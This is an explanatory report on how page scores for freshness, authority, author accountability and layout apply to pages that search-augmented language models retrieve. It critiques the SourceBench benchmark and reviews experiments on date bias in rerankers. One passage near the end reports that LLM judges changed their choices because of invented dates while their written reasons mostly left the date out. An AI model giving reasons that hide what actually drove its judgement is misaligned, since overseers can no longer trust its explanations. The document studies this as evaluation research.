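# Scoring the web pages that language models retrieve: freshness, authority, author accountability and layout clarity

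## How web pages reach AI answers, and what a page score is for

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves web pages and uses them to write its answer. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI Overviews in Google's search results work this way for many questions. Search gives a model information about events after its training ended, and the links in an answer let readers check it. But AI answers also draw on pages with superseded laws, code for software versions that hardly anyone still runs, and anonymous articles published mainly to attract search traffic. One response to this problem is a page score, a number that a person or a program gives a page for one criterion or for several combined.

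### From a question to a cited page

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual steps in order: turn the question into search queries, retrieve candidate passages, rerank them, assemble the text the model will read, and generate an answer with citations.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which the model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model writes the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns the address, title and content of Wikipedia's article on Shannon, along with the date it was last updated, in April 2025. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link to the article and an extract of at most 150 characters.

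Most questions take more searching than that. Google's guide for website owners, announced in May (Google, 2026), gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model sends out several related queries at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". ChatGPT rewrites questions too. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, each asked 20 times to each of two versions of the model. Neither version searched for the user's exact words in any run where the queries were visible, so the candidate pages came from the model's rewritten queries. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English.

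The same recordings show how the pool of pages narrows. GPT-5.5 Instant, the newer of the two versions, issued 1.45 queries per answer on average, received about 23 main candidate pages and cited between six and seven pages, including supporting pages attached to a citation. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which searches in several rounds, issued nearly twelve queries and received about 73 candidates but cited fewer than eight pages. The comparison is rough because Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Thinking on a smaller set of questions. Still, a longer search seems to add far more candidates than citations, and most of the selection happens between retrieval and citation.

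A reranker, a model that reorders the first list of search results before the system uses them, does part of that choosing. The first search has to be fast, so it is crude; the reranker handles fewer items and can examine each more closely. These items can be passages instead of whole pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment that reproduces a full AI search system, cuts each page into passages, scores them against the query, sends the best ones to the reranker and gives the top of the reranked list to the language model. It also pairs every passage with structural information about its page, because a passage on its own has lost that context.

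Extraction trims the text further. The extraction model in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) takes a page's raw HTML and the user's question, and returns only the content relevant to the question. The answering model then doesn't have to process menus and unrelated paragraphs. But extraction could also remove the byline and the date, since they rarely help answer a question. Without the date, a model that might have discounted an old page has no basis for doing so.

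### Where a score can act

The crudest way to use a score is as a filter, which excludes a page before the model reads anything. OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 websites that a search may use, or up to 100 that it may not. Its sample request, on the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Such a list is a page score with only two values, and every page on a site gets the same one. It can exclude useful pages, and these settings would have blocked the Wikipedia article that answered the Shannon question. Filters may also fail to block the listed sites. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that blocked sites appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. That is one user's experience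 with one model, but it is a reason to check the source list instead of trusting the setting.

A ranking signal moves a page up or down the list without removing it. Google's "query deserves freshness" systems, for example, give a page's date heavy weight for some queries and hardly any for others. A search for "earthquake" usually brings up material on preparation, but just after an earthquake it may bring up news.

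It is less clear whether dates influence the later choice of citations. Jiang and colleagues tested how well a page's publication date predicted whether ChatGPT would cite it. Their measure, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Recency had an AUC of 0.48 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.54 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and neither figure differs reliably from chance. The length of the search snippet was a better predictor, with an AUC just over 0.6 for both models. The test covers only pages that the search had already returned, so dates may have influenced which pages it returned.

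A score can also serve as a warning, so that the page stays in the results and the model receives information about it. The last-update date that Anthropic attaches to each search result is a minimal warning. The model can weigh the date or ignore it, and ignoring it is correct for a fact that doesn't change, such as a birth in 1916. Google similarly shows people an advisory when its systems lack confidence in the overall quality of the results for a search.

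Finally, researchers can score pages after a system has answered. This is too late to improve that answer, but it lets them evaluate and compare systems. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses page scores this way, to grade the sources that AI systems and search tools return. Evaluating only the cited pages misses others that the model read, since it has usually read more than it cites. OpenAI offers developers a separate list of every address the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations.

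### Four criteria, and two things they leave out

Freshness is how recently someone published, updated or checked a page. It differs from validity, which is whether the page's content applies to the time the question is about. A fifteen-year-old page on the rules of chess can still be valid, but a page on interest rates can be wrong after a month.

Domain authority is the standing of a whole website as a source. (With capital letters, Domain Authority is a commercial score by the company Moz.) Author accountability is whether an individual page names a real author whose identity and qualifications a reader can check. Ownership transparency is whether the site discloses who owns, runs and funds it. These last two are separate, because a newspaper can be open about its owner and still print unsigned articles.

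Layout clarity is how easily a reader can reach and read the main text despite advertisements, pop-ups and clutter. One component is ad density, the share of the main content area that advertisements take up.

Relevance (how well a page fits a question) and factual accuracy are separate from these four criteria. An official tax page with yesterday's date, a named author and no advertising would do well on all four but be useless to someone who pays tax in another country. An anonymous forum post from 2011, surrounded by banner ads, would do poorly but may give the correct boiling point of ethanol. Jin and colleagues therefore score relevance and accuracy on separate scales. Freshness is not entirely separate from relevance, because how much a page's age matters depends on the question.

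### Why use proxies at all

The four criteria are proxies for reliability. They are easy to observe and tend, with exceptions, to accompany reliable content. Checking the claims themselves would be more direct, but Google explained in an older post about search quality that search engines "do not understand content the way humans do" and often cannot tell from the words alone whether something is wrong. They rely instead on signals, such as the number of good pages that link to a page.

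That reason is weaker now, because a current language model can read a page, pick out its claims and look each of them up. The remaining obstacle is cost. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, before the cost of the text that the model then has to read. If each of 23 candidate pages makes 20 factual claims and each claim needs one search, checking them all takes 460 searches and costs $4.60, for a question whose original search cost a cent or two. Reading the dates on those 23 pages costs almost nothing. A system could check only the ten or so claims that its answer will use, which lowers the price to about ten cents and makes direct checks much more plausible late in the process than early. But each of those searches returns more pages, and the system needs some way to judge which of them are reliable.

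Candidate pages are also hard to grade in advance. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant the same question 20 times, about 44% of the pages it retrieved appeared in only one run. Websites recurred more often than individual pages. The overlap between two runs (the items they share, divided by all the items in either) averaged 0.29 for exact pages and 0.40 for sites. This helps explain the appeal of scoring whole sites, because someone can draw up a list of sites beforehand, while many of the retrieved pages will be ones that nobody has graded.

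Signs of quality that are easy to read are often easy to fake. In *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources*, Kamel Boulos, Roudsari and colleagues (2001) warned about "last updated" dates that a script generates even when the page has not been updated. Search-optimised pages, written mainly to rank in search or to earn citations from AI systems, can imitate the other signs of quality.

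Physicians and librarians used these proxies long before language models could search. In 1997 Silberg and colleagues proposed four benchmarks for medical websites in the American Medical Association's journal, *JAMA*: authorship (who wrote the page, with what credentials), attribution (where its content comes from), disclosure (who owns and pays for the site) and currency (when the page was posted and updated). *Quality of Online Information on Patient-Specific Knee Arthroplasty*, which applies the benchmarks, recommends them as a quick way to spot sites that lack the basics rather than as a full assessment. The best-known library checklist is the CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. EBSCO's *CRAAP Test* credits it to Sarah Blakeslee and other librarians at California State University, Chico, in 2004. It is broader than the JAMA list and leaves more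 to judgement. For example, students using the university's own version, Meriam Library's *Evaluating Information* (2010), decide whether their topic needs current information or whether older sources will work as well. Neither list has an item for layout. The JAMA benchmarks are still in use. In *Quality Assessment of Health Information on Social Media*, none of 100 websites met all four; 94 failed on authorship, but only 13 on currency. *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis*, an analysis of 37 sites, found no correlation between a site's position in the search results and its JAMA score.

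### The person who checks and the model that reads

Those checklists assumed a human reader with the page open. When a search-augmented model answers a question, the model reads the retrieved text, and a person may later open a cited page to check the answer. A page score can serve either reader, but the two do not always need the same thing.

Jin and colleagues wrote their criteria for "the human verifier". In the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that its AI Overviews will make mistakes and tells users to click the supporting links and check important information in more than one place. Even the Shannon answer needs checking, because the extract that accompanies it gives the dates of birth and death but breaks off without mentioning Petoskey. Anyone who wants to confirm the birthplace has to open the article, and a pop-up, a missing date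 or an absent author makes that check harder.

A model's needs differ from a person's, according to *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu and at Chinese research institutes. The paper argues that authority, freshness and presentation help people decide whether a result is worth inspecting, but don't establish that its information is safe to use. A respected site may be the wrong source for a particular fact, a recent page may describe a rule that has lapsed, and a well-presented page may make false claims. A person who inspects the page has some chance of noticing. When the model passes the error on in a fluent answer, the user mostly sees the answer, so the error is harder to detect.

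Layout shows most clearly that the model and the person checking its citation need different things from a page. If a page reproduces the current text of a regulation behind two pop-ups and a column of advertisements, extraction can remove the clutter and give the model the text it needs, but the person who follows the citation still has to get past it. A tidy, signed page about last year's version of the regulation is easy to check but supplies the wrong rule. A single "quality" score would have to misjudge one of these pages for either the model or the person.

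### How to tell whether a score is any good

Hand-grading pages is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores pages or answers against written criteria. To test the judge, they let people score a sample of the same pages and compute the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ones, ignoring sign. For three pages on a scale of 1 to 5:

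- Human scores 4, 2 and 5; judge's scores 3, 2 and 3.
- Distances 1, 0 and 2; mean absolute error (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

An error of 1 is a full step on a five-point scale, enough to rate a good page as middling. Because the calculation leaves out the sign of each error, a judge that is always one point too generous gets the same result as one that is sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, although only the first is easy to correct. The error is also measured against human grades, so if the people who graded the sample believed a fake update date, a judge that makes the same mistake has an error of zero.

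## SourceBench: a five-point scale for each criterion

SourceBench, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in February 2026, rates each page cited by an AI system on eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Three criteria cover the content's accuracy, objectivity and relevance to the question. The other five are freshness, author accountability, ownership transparency, domain authority and layout clarity. Each level has a short written definition.

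### The levels and their rules

These are the levels, in paraphrase, for the five scales that don't judge content.

| Score | Freshness | Author accountability | Ownership transparency | Domain authority | Layout clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dated within the past 6 to 12 months | Named author with a biography and credentials that a reader can check | Street address, phone number, clear leadership and funding | Government or university site, major news outlet, or brand more than ten years old | No intrusive advertising; easy to skim |
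| 4 | One to two years old and still valid | Named staff writer, or a reputable group such as an editorial board | Clear description and named leaders, but no address or phone number | Established commercial brand or niche expert | Banners and sidebars that leave the text clear |
| 3 | Undated general page, perhaps with references to older products | "Admin" or "Team" | Contact form and a vague description, with no names | Working blog or small business with no known reputation | Auto-playing video, fixed footer, heavy advertising |
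| 2 | Obsolete, such as an old law or a discontinued product | No author where a reader would expect one | No information about the owner | Content farm or clickbait network | Pop-ups that the reader has to dismiss; fake articles at the bottom |
| 1 | More than ten years old and wrong because of its age | Invented person or AI-generated face | Signs of a shell company or of deliberate concealment | Known scam, phishing or disinformation site | Overlays, broken layout or malicious redirects |

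To score freshness, the judge looks for a last-updated date, then a publication date. If it finds neither, it looks for clues in the text, such as a mention of a recent graphics card. A last-updated date within a year of January 2026 earns a 5. Jin and colleagues specify that a page from 2012 updated in 2025 also gets a 5. This is fair to maintained reference pages, but the rule applies regardless of what the update changed.

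The freshness scale mixes age with validity. Its upper levels depend mostly on dates and its lowest two on whether the content is obsolete, and the date takes precedence. A page about a repealed law fits the definition of a 2, but gets a 5 if it was updated last month. The scale also has no level for a four-year-old page that is still correct. Such a page is too old for a 4, can't get a 3 because it has a date, and can't get a 2 because it isn't obsolete. The worked examples that Jin and colleagues give the judge fill this gap unevenly: a page from 2021 gets a 2, while a page on the fact-checking site PolitiFact gets a 3 with the note "active ecosystem".

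Two other rules are shortcuts. Any site whose address ends in .gov or .edu automatically gets a 5 for domain authority. Under the second rule, which Jin and colleagues call "Null = Penalty", missing ownership details lower the score for ownership transparency. Their printed judge prompt omits both rules but should produce much the same scores, because its level definitions put government and university sites at 5 and sites with no ownership details at 2.

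The .gov rule is usually right for a tax office or a census bureau, but the ending of an address only shows which type of institution registered it, and someone else may have written the page. American universities host students' personal pages and course essays under .edu, and these get the same 5 as the medical school's advice for patients. The rule also favours the United States, because governments and universities elsewhere mostly use other endings. A page from Britain's National Health Service can still earn a 5, but only if the judge recognises the institution.

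### One invented page on all eight scales

Suppose someone asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent, and an AI system cites a page from Tenant Notebook, a small fictional site. The page dates from 2016 and shows an update in November 2025. Its byline is "Tenant Notebook Team". The "About" page explains what the site does and names its two founders, but gives no address or phone number.

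| Scale | What the page offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A direct and complete answer | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | A plausible rule, with no link to the law | 3 |
| Objectivity | A professional tone that acknowledges the landlord's side | 4 |
| Freshness | An update within the past year | 5 |
| Author accountability | "Team" as the author | 3 |
| Ownership transparency | Named founders, no physical contact details | 4 |
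| Domain authority | A working site without a reputation | 3 |
| Layout clarity | An auto-playing video and a fixed footer | 3 |

Jin and colleagues combine the eight scores into one number out of 100. They multiply each of the three content scores by 1.5, add the other five unchanged, divide the total by the maximum of 47.5, and multiply by 100. For this page, the content scores contribute 1.5 × (5 + 3 + 4) = 18 and the other five contribute 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 18. The total is 36, which gives a score of 75.8. A page with a 1 on every scale would get 20, so scores range from 20 to 100.

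If the legal notice period changed in 2024 and the November 2025 update only repaired a broken link, freshness would stay at 5, but factual accuracy should fall to 1. However, the judge grades the text it receives, and nothing in that text justifies an accuracy score below 3 unless the judge has information about the new rule. Even with an accuracy score of 1, the page would keep 69.5 points. If a university published the same text at a .edu address, the original score would rise from 75.8 to 80.0.

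Each content score has a larger weight than any other single score, but content still supplies less than half of the total, because the other five scores supply 25 of the 47.5 points. Author, owner and domain account for 15 of those 25, and these three scores tend to rise together. A large hospital's website, for example, will usually name its doctors, publish its address and have a long-standing reputation. A system that cites well-known institutions therefore scores higher on all three scales, largely because of that one choice.

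### Where the scales come from: Google's manual for human raters

For author accountability and domain authority, Jin and colleagues cite Google's *General Guidelines* (2024), a manual for the people who rate its search results. A newer edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), dates from September 11, 2025, and was still current in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026). Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes it as a minor update, and Google told the site that the overall guidance had not changed.

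By Google's count in 2023, outside companies employed about 16,000 of these raters. No single rating moves a page up or down in the search results. Google uses the ratings to measure whether its systems are working and to provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. It also pools them into a score out of 100, called information satisfaction. Rijo recounts that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

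Google's raters make two separate judgements. Page Quality, rated from Lowest to Highest with half-steps between, measures how well a page achieves its purpose and how far people can trust it. Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person who searched. SourceBench's relevance scale uses the Needs Met labels, from "Fully Meets" down to "Fails to Meet". Its lowest score for author accountability matches Google's instruction to give the Lowest rating to pages with fake author profiles, including AI-generated portraits attached to AI-generated articles.

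The .gov and .edu rule, however, conflicts with the manual. Google ties reputation to the topic, because a site can be excellent for humorous videos and untrustworthy for financial information. It tells raters that low-quality pages occur on government and academic websites and that even official pages need checking for harm. It also describes "site reputation abuse", in which outsiders publish on an established site to exploit its search ranking. One of its examples is an educational site with sponsored reviews of payday loans. Google wants such pages rated Lowest, but SourceBench would give the same page a 5 for domain authority if it had a .edu address.

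The manual also allows more anonymity. Google expects extensive contact information from shops and banks but much less from a humour site. It accepts usernames on forums, and it accepts that the owner of a personal website may have good reason to leave out a home address. SourceBench requires a physical address and a phone number for a 5 in ownership transparency, whatever the site is for. A programmer who writes a respected blog under her own name can get at most a 4 unless she publishes where she lives or works. This lowers the page's score by only about two points out of 100, but the same requirement applies to every small site, while large organisations meet it easily.

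Google tells its raters not to rate a page on the presence or absence of advertisements alone, because many sites need the income. It doesn't consider a single pop-up with a clear close button a serious distraction. Raters give a page Low if advertisements make its content hard to use, and Lowest if they keep covering the content and are almost impossible to close without clicking them. SourceBench gives a 2 to any page with a pop-up that the reader has to dismiss. Its judge also has to infer the layout from extracted text, whereas Google's raters open the page with their ad blockers turned off.

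SourceBench and Google's manual differ most on freshness. The manual treats it mainly as part of Needs Met, because how recent a page has to be depends on the question. A report on Los Angeles traffic is useless after one day, yet SourceBench's date rule would give yesterday's report a 5. A question about Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth doesn't need a fresh source. The manual calls a 2006 news article about arthritis "extremely stale" and potentially dangerous, but accepts that old pages, such as newspaper archives, can be of high quality. It also warns raters that some sites always display today's date, and suggests checking archived copies to see when the content changed.

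Google and SourceBench also treat serious faults differently. Google rates a page Low for a single low-quality attribute and Lowest for any kind of deception. SourceBench adds up the scores, so high scores on other criteria can offset a serious fault. A page with an invented author and full marks on the other seven scales gets 43.5 / 47.5, or 91.6 out of 100. A demonstrably false page with full marks elsewhere gets 87.4. Using these scales to choose pages for an answer would require an extra rule, such as excluding any page that scores 1 for accuracy or author accountability.

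### How the benchmark works

Jin and colleagues ran 100 queries on twelve systems and scored the 3,996 sources they returned. The queries cover multi-step reasoning, facts, contested topics, everyday community questions and shopping. One is about whether yoga can really detoxify the body, and another is for a short trench coat under $50. Eight of the systems are language models that search the web. The other four are Google Search and three search tools for AI developers: Exa, Gensee and Tavily.

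The judge grades each page in three calls, one for the content, one for freshness and the source, and one for layout. Each call includes a few worked examples and returns a number with a short justification. In Jin and colleagues' public code, the judge is one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The freshness prompt gives the current date as January 25, 2026, so anyone who reuses it has to update that date or the judge will keep treating early 2025 as recent.

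To test the judge, two graduate students labelled 45 pages by hand. The mean absolute error was largest for freshness, at 0.91 of a point. In the text, Jin and colleagues report errors within 0.5 on all scales, which is inconsistent with their table. They also give an average error of 0.20 in the table, although the mean of its eight errors is 0.52. Averaging signed errors, so that overestimates cancel underestimates, could produce a figure as low as 0.20, but that is a different measure. In the abstract, they describe the judge as matching "expert judgments closely", which is too strong, at least for freshness.

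Freshness came out worst, which is odd because much of the work is arithmetic with dates. The gap in the scale may be part of the reason. A person might give a correct page from 2021 a 4 while the judge, following the worked example, gives it a 2, even if both read the date correctly. The human graders may also have used a date shown on the page when the judge had a different one from the search result. Jin and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations, and 45 pages are too few to examine undated, old and recently updated pages separately with any confidence.

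An error of 0.91 is larger than the whole range of the systems' average freshness scores, from 4.06 to 4.74. The averages are still somewhat informative because each covers about 330 pages, enough for random errors to largely cancel. But averaging doesn't remove consistent bias. If the judge scores undated pages too low, for example, it will underrate a system that cites many of them.

### What the ranking can support

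GPT-5 ranked first, and its average scores illustrate the formula. Its content scores were 3.923 for relevance, 4.772 for accuracy and 4.547 for objectivity. These sum to 13.242, which becomes 19.863 when multiplied by 1.5. Adding its other five scores, which sum to 22.468, gives 42.331. Dividing that by 47.5 gives 89.1 out of 100. The same calculation reproduces every system's published score to within about a tenth of a point.

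| System | Freshness | Author | Ownership | Domain | Layout | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.49 | 4.43 | 4.79 | 4.74 | 4.02 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.18 | 3.99 | 4.32 | 4.33 | 3.63 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.34 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 3.34 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.52 | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.18 | 3.34 | 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 | 4.18 | 4.08 | 3.34 | 81.3 |
| Exa | 4.35 | 4.31 | 4.13 | 4.24 | 3.39 | 80.1 |
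| Google Search | 4.06 | 4.13 | 3.88 | 4.23 | 3.75 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.74 | 3.89 | 4.14 | 3.99 | 3.50 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.46 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.96 | 3.42 | 79.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4.36 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.45 | 4.16 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.34 | 78.3 |
| Tavily | 4.45 | 4.03 | 4.04 | 4.16 | 3.33 | 78.3 |

GPT-5's lead of nearly six points is large for this table. The order below second place could easily change, since only 3.5 points separate Gensee in third from Tavily in twelfth. That difference is less than a fifth of a level per scale if spread evenly. Every system scores lowest on layout among the five page signals.

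Freshness explains little of the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro cited the freshest pages but came eighth. Google Search finished above five of the AI systems despite having the lowest freshness score, which Jin and colleagues attribute to less frequent re-indexing, though they did not test that explanation. Google Search's rank makes it hard to accept their conclusion that good sources mostly lie outside ordinary keyword search. They point out that GPT-5 had the smallest overlap with the first five pages of Google results and Tavily the largest, at 55%. But Gemini 3 Pro's overlap was only 21%, and its sources scored lower than Google Search's.

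Scores also varied with the type of question. Shopping queries returned the freshest pages and the worst layouts, presumably because shops and review sites update their prices often and carry a lot of advertising. Factual queries returned pages that scored highest for author, owner and domain but lowest for freshness. Marking a page down for its age could therefore make a system less likely to use the older institutional sources that tend to settle factual questions.

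### A missing criterion in the DeepSeek comparison

Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the model's contribution from the search tool's. DeepSeek's models had no built-in web search, so the team could choose which tool to connect. They paired a chat model and a reasoning model with Gensee and Tavily, the highest- and lowest-ranked of the three search tools. The chat model with Gensee came first, and the researchers concluded that good search can substitute for advanced reasoning and even outperform it.

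The totals in this table don't follow from the scores beside them. For the reasoning model with Tavily, the three content scores contribute 1.5 × (4.190 + 4.603 + 4.034) = 19.24 and the other five contribute 21.43. The sum is 40.67 out of 47.5, or 85.6 out of 100, but the published total is 75.8.

| Combination | Published total | Total by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model with Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
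| Reasoning model with Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning model with Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Chat model with Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |

The cause appears to be that domain authority was left out of the sum. Omitting it while keeping the divisor at 47.5 gives almost exactly the four published totals. The omission lowers every total by nine or ten points. It also changes which system comes first, because the reasoning model with Tavily has the higher domain authority, 4.655 against 4.462, and moves ahead when that score is restored.

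Its lead is only 0.24 of a point, far too small to show that either combination is better. These figures therefore don't support the claim that good search outperforms reasoning, but they do support the weaker claim that better search helps about as much as reasoning. With Tavily, switching from the chat model to the reasoning model adds 6.6 points. With the chat model, switching from Tavily to Gensee adds 6.4. Making both changes gives a score of 83.4, which is lower than making either one alone.

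Jin and colleagues examined one shopping query to see how reasoning might compensate for weaker search. The user wanted a laptop that met several requirements. Tavily returned pages that each focused on one requirement, and the chat model used them without searching further. The reasoning model identified the requirements those pages didn't cover and searched again. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single query.

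Yiying Zhang, the paper's senior author, is affiliated with Gensee, whose product ranks third overall and first among the search tools. The dropped column favours Gensee. That could easily be an accident, and Gensee's score in the main ranking matches the formula. Still, the affiliation is a reason for someone outside the project to repeat the comparison.

SourceBench keeps a public leaderboard, and anyone can run the published code on a public set of queries. For an official entry, developers give the SourceBench team access to their system, or send its answers with the cited URLs, and the team scores them on hidden queries. Hiding the queries prevents developers from tuning their systems to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking official scores, which matters more when a member of the team has a connection to one of the products.

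### What the correlations show

Jin and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of the eight scales, over the pages from all systems, to see whether the scales measure different things. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. The three content scores formed one correlated group. Author accountability, ownership transparency and domain authority formed another, with the strongest correlation between ownership and domain. This second group supports the suspicion that the weighted score counts institutional standing more than once.

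Freshness had a correlation near zero with everything else. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that AI systems treat a page's age as entirely independent of its other qualities, but there could be other explanations. Random error in a score pulls its correlations towards zero, and the judge made its largest errors on freshness. Every system also averaged above 4 for freshness, so many pages must have had the same high score, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The sample also included only pages that the systems had already chosen. Across the web as a whole, abandoned pages may well be worse in other ways too.

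Jin and colleagues compared source scores with accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. GPT-5 did best, with 18.3% of its answers matching the reference answer exactly, and GPT-4o did worst, with 5%. They report that factual accuracy of the sources went with better answers. Surprisingly, author accountability correlated negatively with answer accuracy, which, taken literally, means that systems that cited pages by identifiable experts gave worse answers.

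This comparison has only nine data points, one for each system that writes answers. The source scores in the HotpotQA table are repeated from the main ranking and averaged over all 100 queries, so they cover pages about trench coats and yoga, not just the pages used for HotpotQA answers. The table also doesn't reproduce the published negative correlation between author accountability and answer accuracy. The correlation across its nine rows is about +0.41, or −0.36 without GPT-5. The published correlation may come from scores for the HotpotQA pages alone, but a correlation that changes sign when one system is removed gives no reason to trust or distrust named authors. The correlation between factual accuracy and answer accuracy changes less, from about 0.8 with GPT-5 to 0.6 without it.

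Source quality was no more reliable a predictor of how well models handled contested topics. Jin and colleagues say that it largely determines how well an answer covers different perspectives, and GPT-5 did rank first for both source quality and coverage. But Grok 4.1 Fast had the second-best sources and came eighth of nine for coverage. Gemini 3 Flash, whose sources ranked near the bottom, was the best at acknowledging that a question is disputed.

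## Freshness as age: an experiment that changed only the date

SourceBench's judge rewards recent dates because it is instructed to. A reranker usually has the simpler task of putting the most relevant passages first. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models doing this task favour newer text. They put invented publication dates in front of passages without changing the passages.

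### Dates that ran against the ranking

The passages came from two test collections of the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems. The 2021 collection supplied 53 queries and the 2022 collection 76. For each query, BM25, a keyword-matching formula, picked 100 passages, and a language model reordered them by relevance. The model did this in overlapping groups of ten because 100 passages are too many for one prompt.

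Fang and colleagues then added a line such as "Published on: 2025/01/01" to the start of every passage. They gave the passage that the model had ranked last the date January 1, 2025, and made each passage above it one year older, so the top passage was dated 1926. The model reranked the dated list with the same prompt, which asked only about relevance. If it had followed only the dates, it would have almost reversed the list.

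The two main measures are the rank shift and the year shift. The rank shift is the number of places a passage moves in either direction, averaged over the list. The year shift is the change in the average invented date of the top ten. At the start, the top ten have the dates 1926 to 1935. Suppose the passages ranked 14th and 30th, dated 1939 and 1955, replace the ones ranked 9th and 10th, dated 1934 and 1935. The sum of the ten dates rises by 25 years, so the top ten is 2.5 years newer on average.

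In a separate test, each model chose the more relevant of two passages from the 2021 collection that human graders had given the same relevance grade. Fang and colleagues then dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked it to choose again. They ran this test on only four models to save money.

| Model | Average rank shift (2021 / 2022 queries) | Top ten newer by, in years | Largest single move, in ranks | Preferences reversed |
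|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 95 / 85 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 1.3 / 1.9 | 69 / 86 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 70 / 79 | not tested |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.0 / 5.3 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 93 / 89 | 25% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.6 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 82 / 83 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 61 / 81 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 1.5 | 77 / 87 | 9% |

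The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer for every model. Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same company, but in the pair test the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model reversed 30% of its choices between highly relevant passages, more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. Even GPT-4o, which had the smallest average rank shift, moved one passage 79 places.

### How much of the movement the dates explain

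The list results probably overstate the effect. The top ten starts with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that enters from below makes it newer. Fang and colleagues treat every year shift above zero as a sign that the model favours newer passages, but random reshuffling would also give a positive number. A language model's ranking can depend on the order in which it receives the passages, and the second run started from a different order than the first. They don't report a second run without dates, which would have shown how much the passages move anyway. Their significance tests can't replace this control because the tests compare the shifts with zero.

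The size of the year shift also depends on the arbitrary spacing between dates. Neighbouring ranks were dated one year apart, so "4.8 years newer" means that the new top ten came from positions 4.8 places lower on average. If the dates had been a month apart, the same reshuffle would have made the top ten 4.8 months newer.

The pair test is better evidence because the two passages stay in the same order. But it lacks a trial with the same date on both passages, which would show how many close choices flip when any extra line is added to the prompt. The reversals may do little harm, since people had graded both passages as equally relevant and a newer date is a reasonable tie-breaker for many questions, though a bad one if the date is wrong or the older passage is the better source.

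### Tests on newer models

These seven models date from 2023 and 2024. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models, some of them newer, as LLM judges that choose between two answers. They labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels, which is a better control than Fang and colleagues had. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 13 points more often. On creative writing, where a date should hardly matter, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points. Most of the judges never mentioned the date in their written reasons, so those reasons are a poor guide to whether a date influenced the score.

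Dates remain a problem for models from 2026 when the question depends on them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% correctly when given only the right evidence and 65% when also given outdated pages. Swapping the timestamps of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. The model's preference for the newest page is usually sensible when someone wants the latest figure, so the error comes from the false date.

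The strongest recent models are much better at ignoring a date that is irrelevant to the question. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit. In one case, the August 2024 version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question was about July 16, 2025. Each version also had a collection date, the day someone supposedly downloaded it, which doesn't affect the correct answer.

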